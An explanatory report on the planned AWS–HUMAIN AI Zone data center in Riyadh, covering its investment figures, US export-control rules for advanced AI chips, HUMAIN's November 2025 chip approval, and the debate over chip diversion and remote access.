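# The AWS–HUMAIN "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia

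## The two companies, the cloud region and the chip rules before May 2025

The AI Zone is a data-center site in Riyadh where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company, intend to train and run AI models. They announced it in May 2025 as a plan worth more than $5 billion, and it is still a plan as of December 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), the companies aim to make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available there by 2028. The site would use advanced American-designed chips, which require a US government license for export to Saudi Arabia.

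### AWS and HUMAIN

AWS rents out servers, databases and storage in its data centers, which customers use over the internet. The business dates from 2006, and by March 2024 Amazon counted more than 240 services, which it ran from 33 geographic regions. Its Saudi customers already included the telecom companies stc and Mobily and the dairy producer Almarai, although AWS had no region in the kingdom.

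Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched HUMAIN in May 2025 and owns it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's de facto ruler, chairs both the fund and the company. Tareq Amin, a former telecoms executive, is HUMAIN's chief executive. US officials reviewing a chip license for HUMAIN are therefore considering a sale to the Saudi state, or something very close to it.

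Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists HUMAIN's offerings as an Arabic-language model called Allam, a chatbot (Humain Chat), a line of computers (Horizon), a product called Humain One, and data centers whose capacity could reach several gigawatts. The AI Zone is modest by comparison, since its 50 megawatts is a twentieth of one gigawatt. The article also names eight technology partners: AWS, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI. HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public but has given neither a date nor a size for the offering.

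### The AWS Region, and how a site for AI chips differs

AWS made its first large commitment to Saudi Arabia in March 2024, fourteen months before HUMAIN existed. It planned to build an AWS Region, a group of data-center sites that together serve one part of the world. Each site, called an Availability Zone, has its own power, cooling and physical security. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut at one should leave the others running, but close enough that a program can use several at once with little delay.

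The Saudi Region was to open in 2026 with three zones, and Amazon said it planned to invest more than $5.3 billion in the kingdom. The region's two selling points were giving local users faster responses and letting organizations keep their data inside the country if they wanted or had to.

The Region's $5.3 billion appears to be separate from the AI Zone's $5 billion. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *Amazon Web Invests $10.3 Billion in Saudi Arabia* (September 2026) that the $5.3 billion is part of more than $10.3 billion of AWS capital investment in the kingdom. Subtracting the Region's share leaves about $5 billion, which matches the AI Zone figure.

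The two facilities also do different work. An ordinary cloud region runs many largely unrelated programs, such as a bank's database or a shop's website, and when a server fails, another takes over its work. Training a large AI model means running a single program on thousands of chips at once. Each chip processes its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next step, and this cycle repeats for weeks. One slow link can delay all the chips, so the builder packs them tightly together. Distance from the customer hardly matters for training. Running a finished model to answer users' questions is less demanding and closer to normal cloud work, though it uses much the same chips. AWS and HUMAIN intend the AI Zone for both training and running models.

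The chips are accelerators, which perform large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Neural networks consist mostly of that arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market. Amazon designs an alternative, Trainium, which it installs in its data centers and rents to customers. Trainium makes AWS less dependent on Nvidia's supply and prices, but developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it will run on Trainium.

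A large group of accelerators is of little use for training unless a fast network connects them. An AWS UltraCluster consists of thousands of accelerators at one location, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on the same job.

Electricity limits how many chips a site can run. A single cabinet of Nvidia's recent top systems draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet of ordinary servers, and cooling it takes additional power. Developers therefore give the size of AI sites in megawatts as often as in chips. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, so a promised number of megawatts can be roughly checked against a promised number of chips.

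Most customers never deal with the hardware. Through Amazon Bedrock, a company sends text to a model made by Anthropic, Meta or Amazon, receives the model's output, and typically pays according to the amount of text. The customer can be anywhere in the world and never takes possession of a chip. This arrangement fits poorly with export law, which developed around the shipment of goods.

### Which chips the United States controls

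The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and grants licenses, introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later, it revised the technical criteria for controlled chips and extended the controls to more countries. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17, 2023.

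The test rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice one can multiply the data-sheet speed by the bit length. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, and multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on the same scale.

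A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is subject to export controls. In the rule's example, a chip reaches that threshold with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. The rule disregards the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise, which chips reach only when many of the numbers are zero.

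The TPP threshold is low for a modern AI site. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold. AWS rates Trainium2, its 2024 chip, at about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP above 10,000. The rule covers custom-built accelerators as well as GPUs, so AWS could not avoid it by filling the site with its own chips.

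A second test keeps designers from avoiding the control by making smaller chips. It uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 comes under the same control if its performance density is 5.92 or more. BIS lists chips that meet either test under entry 3A090.a of its control list, and a tier of less powerful chips under 3A090.b.

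### How Saudi Arabia came to need a license

US export law divides countries into groups. The 2023 rule requires a license to send these chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belongs to one of two groups of closer partners, A:5 and A:6. D:5 covers countries under arms embargoes, including China, and D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia was in D:4 and in neither partner group, so sending these chips there required a license from November 2023.

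The license requirement depends on the destination, regardless of the buyer. AWS would need a license to move its own accelerators into its own building in Riyadh, just as HUMAIN's suppliers would need one to sell to HUMAIN. The Bureau of Industry and Security created an exception that allows some shipments to D:1 and D:4 countries without a license, but it excludes 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centers, which are the chips an AI site would need.

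Under the rule, however, officials were to presume approval of license applications for D:4 countries, so a Saudi company could, on paper, expect to get a license. They were to presume denial for D:5 countries and for any buyer elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh, that had its headquarters or its parent company's headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

The rule did less to address a Chinese company that rented time on a chip in Riyadh without importing anything. BIS knew of this problem, and in the same document it asked the public what further rules it might need for customers who develop powerful models on a cloud provider's machines, and how a provider could tell that a customer was doing so.

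### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirmed in a correction that February. Eighteen allies and partners, not including Saudi Arabia, got an exception that let most of their trade continue without licenses.

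For countries outside the favored group, the main change was a quota. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would have presumed approval until a country's total imports of controlled chips passed a set allocation, and refused applications after that. Large data-center operators could avoid the quota by obtaining an authorization. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could apply for a single authorization to build almost anywhere, while a company from a country like Saudi Arabia could apply only for named locations. The scheme would therefore have favored an American operator over a Saudi one for a site in Riyadh. It also put controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models.

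Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

This removed the license requirement for much of the world, but Saudi Arabia was freed only from the quota. In an analysis of the rules as of July 2026, the law firm Covington found that BIS was enforcing the license requirement for 3A090.a chips as it had stood before January 13, 2025. That version applied to destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 outside the two partner groups, and so to Saudi Arabia. The text of the regulations still contained the worldwide requirement, which also covered Saudi Arabia. Under either version, a company that wanted to put advanced accelerators in Riyadh after May 2025 had to apply to BIS for a license.

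BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by press release. A year later, on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescinding regulation also restored the earlier license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5.

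BIS's second announcement on May 13, 2025, covered the use of chips after delivery. According to Covington's summary, an exporter may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy also covers Americans who provide services that support such training. It did not restrict ordinary commercial training for Chinese customers, so a data center in Riyadh could still rent accelerators to a Chinese company as long as nobody involved had reason to suspect one of those uses.

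## May 2025: what the $5 billion plan promised

AWS and HUMAIN announced the AI Zone on May 13, 2025, the day President Donald Trump landed in Riyadh to begin a tour of the Gulf. Companies from both countries brought deals to a Saudi-US Investment Forum held in the city during the visit.

Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The deals the White House itemized total about $283 billion, and a single arms agreement makes up half of that. According to Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025), the arms purchases were nearly twice the kingdom's defense budget for the year, and some of the promised money might never arrive. The White House's list did not include the AI Zone. The list's main technology item was a planned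 $80 billion investment across the two countries by Google, Oracle, AMD and three other companies.

HUMAIN, which was only days old, also announced agreements with three American chip designers:

- NVIDIA (2025) and HUMAIN planned up to 500 megawatts of Saudi data centers with several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.
- AMD (2025) and HUMAIN said they would invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, at sites stretching from Saudi Arabia to the United States.
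- Qualcomm (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding to develop data centers and supply chips for them, without giving a sum or a capacity.

Some of these numbers changed within six months. In November 2025, HUMAIN and Nvidia revised their plan to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage* reports that, in the same month, HUMAIN and AMD formed a joint venture with the network-equipment maker Cisco. The venture aims for up to one gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts.

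### The terms

In the joint press release, which Amazon published on May 13, AWS and HUMAIN announced "plans to invest" more than $5 billion in a partnership to build the AI Zone. They mentioned no signed contract or payment schedule.

The plan centers on AWS servers dedicated to AI work and connected by UltraCluster networks. Customers would use them through three existing AWS products, Bedrock, SageMaker and Amazon Q. SageMaker is a set of tools for developers who train and run their own models, and Amazon Q is an assistant that writes software and answers questions from a company's own documents. AWS already sold all of these elsewhere, so the change for Saudi customers was having them in the kingdom, with a large stock of accelerators to run them.

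HUMAIN would be a customer of AWS as well as a partner. It planned to build AI products with AWS technology and sell them to its own clients. The two companies would also develop a marketplace where Saudi government bodies could find, install and manage AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence.

The remaining terms were less specific, and the companies attached no budget to them. AWS and HUMAIN intended to "spur the growth" of Arabic language models, including HUMAIN's Allam, but did not say whether that meant computing time, money or staff. Saudi startups would get access to AWS Activate, an existing support program for young companies. AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center would work with HUMAIN on uses of AI in government, energy, healthcare and education.

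The companies cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would contribute $130 billion to the Saudi economy by 2030. That figure covers all AI in the economy, not just the AI Zone. In August 2026, Amazon used the same figure but credited it to a report that AWS had commissioned from the research firm IDC.

### The training pledges

AWS's most specific promises in May 2025 were about training. It committed to work with the Public Investment Fund to train 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and generative AI, with a focus on two AWS certifications. It also promised 10,000 women a free introductory course in its cloud. The training is commercially useful to AWS too, because people who earn these certificates have learned to use AWS products.

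Both programs were already running. Amazon started the Amazon Academy, which was to deliver the 100,000 places, in early 2023. Its target then was to train more than 30,000 Saudis over three years in logistics, retail and cloud technology, according to Zawya's *Amazon Academy launches in Saudi Arabia in collaboration with MCIT* (2023). AWS announced the women's program in March 2024, together with the Saudi cloud region, and limited it to 4,000 places, according to Amazon's *AWS to launch an infrastructure region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Global Knowledge, which teaches the course, was advertising it by August 2024 in *Empowering Women in Saudi Arabia with Free AWS Cloud Practitioner Training* (2024).

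AWS did not say whether the earlier targets count toward the later ones. If they do, the AI Zone announcement added about 70,000 places to the Academy and at least 6,000 to the women's course.

It also set no deadline in May 2025. One appeared in 2026, when the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) and AWS launched courses for more than 20,000 people, about half of them in AI and machine learning and the rest in cloud computing. MCIT's *Communications Ministry, Amazon Web Services Partner to Qualify over 20,000 Citizens* (2026) describes the courses, and GDN Online reported that the partners aimed to reach 100,000 Saudis by 2030. In its August 2026 statement, Amazon counted more than 680,000 people trained across the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey. It gave no total for Saudi Arabia, so progress toward the 100,000 is hard to judge.

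### What the announcement left out

AWS and HUMAIN said much less about the data center. They placed it "in the Kingdom" but named no city. They promised "world-class semiconductors" without giving a number or a manufacturer, and did not name Trainium and Nvidia's GB300 until November. They also gave no figure for electrical power and no opening date. The release's only date for new infrastructure, 2026, is for the AWS Region.

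The plan gave no power figure, so nobody could check what the $5 billion was supposed to buy. AMD's deal, worth up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts, allows a crude comparison. At up to $20 million per megawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 250 megawatts. AWS and HUMAIN later set a target of 50 megawatts for 2028, which would come to $100 million per megawatt, or five times AMD's rate. This gap does not show that the AI Zone is overpriced, because companies count different things in such totals. AMD's figure may leave out much of the cost of a working site, or the 50 megawatts may be only the first part of what the $5 billion is meant to cover.

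The companies also did not mention export licenses, although no advanced accelerator could legally go to Riyadh without one. That day, AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks to its own HUMAIN agreement. This was standard legal text in a list of several dozen risks, so it is weak evidence that AMD expected trouble. Nvidia published a shorter list and, like Amazon, did not mention export rules.

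Trump's revocation of the AI Diffusion Rule removed only the quota, and the AWS, AMD and Nvidia projects each still needed a license. Some press coverage gave the impression that the problem had gone away. For example, Jackson (2025), in *Amazon, AMD Launch Multibillion Dollar AI Projects in Saudi Arabia*, wrote that the revocation allowed the deals to take place.

### Who pays

AWS and HUMAIN have never published how they divide the $5 billion. The subheading of the May release describes a "joint investment" in AI infrastructure, AWS services, and training. The companies have not explained what they meant by AWS services. If the item includes HUMAIN's own purchases of those services, some of the "investment" would be revenue for AWS.

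Further down, the release gives the $5.3 billion that Amazon is investing in the Region, then describes the AI Zone as "an additional investment" and part of AWS's long-term commitment to the kingdom. This wording confirms that the two sums are separate, but it also makes it easier to conclude that AWS is paying both.

News reports described the investment differently. MT Newswires' *Amazon Web Services Announces $5 Billion AI Partnership With Saudi Arabia's Humain* (2025) says AWS would invest the $5 billion, in partnership with HUMAIN. The Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN, AWS launch $5 billion AI Zone in Saudi Arabia* (2025) mentions an investment of more than $5 billion but does not say who would make it. Jackson reported that AWS would invest $5.3 billion "in HUMAIN", which attributes the Region's money to the AI Zone and makes a construction plan sound like the purchase of a stake in the company.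 More than a year later, the headline of PPC Land's *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI zone by 2028* (2026) also attributed the $5.3 billion to the AI Zone, although the article correctly assigns it to the Region.

The companies' later statements suggest that they are sharing the cost. *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), which Amazon released in November, describes the $5 billion as a "joint plan". In the same release, Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, spoke of combining HUMAIN's "local expertise and investment" with AWS technology, which implies that HUMAIN is putting in money. Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, referred to a "groundbreaking commercial model" but gave no details. HUMAIN still used the phrase "joint plan" in a May 2026 release that AAP carried.

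The best evidence that AWS is paying for everything came in September 2026, when Madhavi Reddy, who heads AWS in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, spoke to Al-Eqtisadiah at a technology conference in Riyadh. She was the source for the newspaper's figure of more than $10.3 billion in AWS capital investment, which equals the total announced for the Region and the AI Zone.

If AWS counts $10.3 billion as its own capital investment, that figure includes the whole AI Zone sum, and HUMAIN would contribute either nothing or money on top of that sum. Arab News' *Why Amazon is betting big on Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions* (2025), which draws on interviews at AWS's Seattle headquarters, similarly reports that AWS is committing "a further $5 billion" to the AI Zone.

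However, there are good reasons to doubt this reading. Both plans were for "more than" the stated amount, so a total taken from AWS's actual budgets would be unlikely to come to exactly $10.3 billion. Someone seems to have added the figures in the two press releases, which anyone could have done without knowing who was paying. Middle East AI News' *AWS, HUMAIN launch $5 billion AI Zone in Saudi Arabia* did this at the time of the original announcement and credited the full $10.3 billion to AWS. The $5 billion also includes training, which is not normally capital spending.

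The $10.3 billion figure is also Al-Eqtisadiah's paraphrase of Reddy, not a direct quotation. The article puts the AI Zone's cost at more than $5 billion without naming a payer. AWS's written statement from the same conference lists $5.3 billion for the Region but no amount for the AI Zone. The $10.3 billion is probably AWS's or the newspaper's total for AWS's Saudi plans. It does not establish that AWS will pay HUMAIN's part, and it covers planned rather than actual spending.

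An older figure adds to the confusion. In March 2024, over a year before the AI Zone, Fortune (2024) reported a Saudi announcement of more than $10 billion for data centers. That total covered several companies and included AWS's $5.3 billion.

The Saudi state may not supply all of HUMAIN's share, whatever its size. In *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout, Taps Cisco and AMD*, Kruppa quoted Amin as wanting a "considerable sum" of HUMAIN's capital to come from outside investors. In an interview for Semafor's *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, Amin said that HUMAIN sells its capacity before deploying it because it needs predictable revenue to raise debt and equity from third parties. He was describing HUMAIN's data centers in general, but if the company finances the AI Zone the same way, its contribution will depend on finding customers before the chips arrive.

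## November 2025: 150,000 accelerators and a conditional export approval

AWS and HUMAIN first gave a figure for the AI Zone's hardware on November 19, 2025, at a US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. They planned to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh. The same day, the US Commerce Department authorized HUMAIN to buy advanced American chips equivalent to no more than 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

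### The expanded plan

The 150,000 accelerators would include both GB300s and AWS's own Trainium chips. Amazon did not say how many of each there would be or which generation of Trainium it meant. Some news coverage did not distinguish between the two. For example, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) described all 150,000 as Nvidia chips. The number is a maximum, and the companies set no date for reaching it.

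AWS would contribute its servers, its hardware partnership with Nvidia and its AI software, which now included AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. As well as being a partner and customer, HUMAIN would join the AWS Solution Provider Program, through which other companies resell AWS services.

The companies did not say which of them would own the building or the accelerators, whose employees would work there, or who would decide which customers to accept. They applied the phrase "provide, deploy and manage" to both companies jointly. These omissions make it hard to say which export license the site needs and how secure it would be.

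AWS also became HUMAIN's "preferred AI partner globally", a phrase the companies did not define. It cannot mean exclusive, because Kahn reported that HUMAIN agreed in the same week to build a 500-megawatt data center with Nvidia chips for Elon Musk's company xAI.

AWS and HUMAIN want customers around the world as well as in Saudi Arabia. The Saudis are pitching low prices. According to Kahn, they expect cheap energy and easy permitting to let the country run AI software for 30% less than in the United States. Tareq Amin called the AI Zone the beginning of a "multi-gigawatt journey" for the two companies.

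### The export approval

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers HUMAIN and G42, an Emirati AI company. The department wrote that "both companies" could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which might mean a shared total. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that each company would get that amount. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2025) valued 35,000 Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, at roughly $1 billion.

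The approvals followed a US-Saudi memorandum of understanding on AI and months of negotiation, partly about China. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the memorandum protects American technology "from foreign influence" but lists none of its terms.

HUMAIN must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS is to monitor whether it does. Little else about the requirements is public. The Commerce Department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when it announced the approval. People familiar with the negotiations told Hawkins that the agreements with the two countries include terms against passing sensitive technology to adversaries, but they would not describe the conditions on the chips themselves.

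When the Gulf deals were first announced, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested conditions for them. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) recommended that buyers cut financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, meet cybersecurity standards, report regularly on where the chips were, and get US permission before any chip changed owners. HUMAIN has accepted some form of reporting, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the other conditions are in its license.

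Supporters of the sale also wanted more disclosure. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman called on the Commerce Department to publish the requirements and define the time between approval and delivery. He argued on commercial grounds that companies cannot plan a data center around rules they have not seen, and that AI chips lose much of their value if they sit unused too long for lack of a building or a permit.

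### How far 35,000 GB300s would go

HUMAIN's approval for 35,000 chips would cover 23% of the 150,000 accelerators if all of them were GB300s. HUMAIN also needs that allowance for the Saudi part of its plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. The approval equals less than 6% of that total, although Middle East AI News wrote that it let HUMAIN's Nvidia plans "proceed without delay".

Trainium chips complicate the comparison because they are slower than GB300s but still fast enough to need an export license. The two can be compared by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US rules.

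AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists speeds for Trainium2 and Trainium3, the two latest generations at the time. Only a chip's highest TPP counts, which Trainium2 reaches on 16-bit numbers and Trainium3 on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a GB300 cabinet of 72 GPUs, or 15,000 trillion per GPU. None of these speeds relies on skipping zeros.

| Chip | Speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips equal to one GB300 GPU | Chips equal to 35,000 GB300 GPUs |
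|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 667 (16-bit) | 10,672 | 5.6 | about 197,000 |
| Trainium3 | 2,517 (8-bit) | 20,136 | 3.0 | about 104,000 |
| GB300 GPU | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 1 | 35,000 |

Trainium2 has more than twice the threshold TPP of 4,800 and Trainium3 more than four times.

On these figures, HUMAIN's allowance could cover 150,000 Trainium2 chips, with room to swap about 10,000 of them for GB300 GPUs. It could not cover 150,000 Trainium3 chips, which would count as about 50,000 GB300s before counting any Nvidia chips. Trainium3 is the more likely choice for a new site. AWS made it generally available two weeks after the Washington announcement, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

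Waiting for Trainium4 would make the shortfall worse. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports that AWS is aiming for at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit speed and three times its 8-bit speed. Either speed would give Trainium4 a TPP of about 60,000, so each chip would use as much of the allowance as one GB300 GPU.

This assumes that a "GB300" is one GPU, but Nvidia also uses such names for larger units. Nvidia defines the previous model's "superchip", the GB200, as one general-purpose processor with two GPUs, and its GB300 cabinets keep the same ratio. If the Commerce Department was counting superchips, HUMAIN's allowance would double to 70,000 GPUs. The AI Zone could then hold 150,000 accelerators if no more than about 30,000 were GB300 GPUs and the rest were Trainium3. However, the department wrote "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which sounds more like single GPUs. The $1 billion estimate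 also works out to about $29,000 each, a plausible price for one GPU but low for a superchip, though this only shows how a journalist interpreted the number.

The Commerce Department has not published its method for calculating equivalents either. TPP is the obvious candidate, because applicants for AI chip licenses must state the total TPP of what they want to export, under the rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was still sorting chips by TPP that January. But if officials compared chips on 8-bit arithmetic alone, a GB300 GPU would equal two Trainium3 chips instead of three, and the allowance would cover only about 70,000 Trainium3 chips.

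These units can be misleading, as an earlier license shows. In September 2025, Microsoft received permission to send chips to the UAE. The Associated Press (2025) reported the amount as more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including GB300s, but according to The Nightly, the license was for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Converted by TPP, that is only about 5,000 GB300s. HUMAIN's approval would be seven times as large by that measure, although the reported number is smaller.

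### Does HUMAIN's approval cover AWS's chips?

The Commerce Department authorized HUMAIN to "purchase" chips. That wording fits GB300s that HUMAIN buys and installs in the AI Zone, but it fits Trainium poorly because AWS usually keeps its accelerators and rents out time on them. If AWS ships its own chips to a site it runs, HUMAIN buys a service rather than hardware.

Under the application rules, too, a license based on HUMAIN's orders from Nvidia might not cover AWS's equipment. An exporter has to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity in that document. A contract between AWS and HUMAIN might support a separate application, but neither company has described one.

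The best evidence comes from the UAE. Hawkins reported that BIS had licensed Microsoft and Oracle to use advanced chips in projects there, and that those approvals did not cover Emirati companies such as G42. G42 had to wait for its own approval. If BIS handles Saudi Arabia the same way, AWS would need a separate license for the accelerators it owns, and those chips would not count against HUMAIN's 35,000.

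This inference is based on another country. The Commerce Department named neither AWS nor the AI Zone in its statement, and AWS and HUMAIN did not mention licenses in theirs. The department said it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia, so the approval was not necessarily the last. A separate AWS license would make 150,000 accelerators much easier to reach, but much of the plan would then depend on a permission that nobody had announced that day.

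### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Critics had been arguing against the Gulf deals since Trump's visit in May, and the approval did not settle the dispute. Most of the public critics were Democrats in Congress, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rush to Cut AI Gulf Deals Opens Rift With China Hawks* (2025) reported that some administration officials were also worried. Much of the criticism was about the far larger UAE plans, and not all of it applies to a site in Riyadh that AWS helps to run.

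One fear was that someone would divert chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, most likely in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in Riyadh in May 2025 that there was no such risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia" (Reuters, carried by WBOW). He made a better argument in June, at an AWS event in Washington, when he said that the chips come in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so inspectors can easily check that they are still there (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

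Sacks's point is persuasive for the AI Zone. Nvidia sells the GB300 as a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs, and AWS would soon notice a missing cabinet because cloud companies charge for the use of their machines and monitor them constantly. As an American company, AWS would also have to answer to US prosecutors for a violation. But a thief could take a cabinet apart, so the argument still depends on AWS controlling the building and the inventory, and the companies have not said that it will.

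Remote access is harder to police because a Chinese company can use chips in Riyadh without moving them. Seven Democratic members of Congress raised the issue in May in *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), saying the administration had obtained no "credible security assurances" that would keep adversaries off the chips. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) said it was unclear whether the deals would restrict who could use the chips. National Security Council spokesman James Hewitt replied that the administration would keep the most advanced technology out of adversaries' hands, but Axios reported no explanation of how it would do so.

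Having an American operator helps prevent customers from misusing the chips, which counting server cabinets cannot do. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that Washington should prefer joint ventures with American companies, or their subsidiaries, because officials would have more ways to control misuse. But they added that US companies have "limited visibility into how their customers use their chips". AWS can see who pays for an account and how much computing it uses, but it may not know what model the customer is training, or for whom.

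How much this matters depends on the service. AWS and HUMAIN intend to sell both access to models through Bedrock and rental of large clusters. A customer who only queries a model through Bedrock has no direct control of the accelerators, but one who rents a large cluster can train a new model and take it elsewhere.

AWS may also have to rely on HUMAIN to check customers' identities if HUMAIN, as a reseller, signs them up. The companies have not explained how they would divide this work. An American operator is therefore a weaker safeguard here than at a site where AWS deals with every customer itself.

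Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have barred military and intelligence uses and stopped Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely. They would have let other Chinese customers stay, since it suits the United States to have them depend on foreign cloud services. BIS's policy at the time also allowed ordinary Chinese customers, though the unpublished conditions of HUMAIN's approval may have forbidden them.

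### Saudi Arabia's ties to China

Eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state on May 19, 2025. They pointed out that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and AI chips, and held exercises with China's military (Senate Democrats, 2025). They warned that the Chinese military could use Gulf data centers to train models for use against American troops.

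According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. Huawei's cloud business was also helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Kahn added that Aramco had been open about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These examples show that HUMAIN's owner, the Saudi state, does business with the companies that worry Washington, but they don't involve HUMAIN directly or show that American chips have reached China.

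In October 2025, while HUMAIN was waiting for export approval, Amin said the company would never buy from Huawei and had given US officials detailed guarantees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The promise reduces the chance of a Chinese supplier having access to HUMAIN's network. It matters less at the AI Zone, where AWS would presumably choose most of the equipment anyway. It also does not cover Chinese customers or investors, or bind Aramco or the Saudi ministries.

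Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, criticized the approval in a statement published by the committee's Democrats on November 20 (*Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). He said that both buyers had "deep ties to Beijing" and that the approval came without guardrails. The second claim goes too far, because the Commerce Department had announced the day before that the approval carried conditions. But those conditions were secret, so it was reasonable for him to demand a briefing on what the administration was doing to protect the technology.

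### Computing power outside the United States

The critics argued on economic grounds that chips sent to the Gulf would be unavailable to American developers. The senators noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were already sold out until the end of 2025. Warner and the other six members feared that the United States would eventually rely on the Middle East for AI as it once had for oil.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, arguing that the deals would strengthen America's supply of computing power and that the government could deal with the security risks. Soliman similarly argued that the United States must build capacity abroad to stay ahead of China. These analysts were counting chips under American influence in any country, while the members of Congress were counting only those on American soil.

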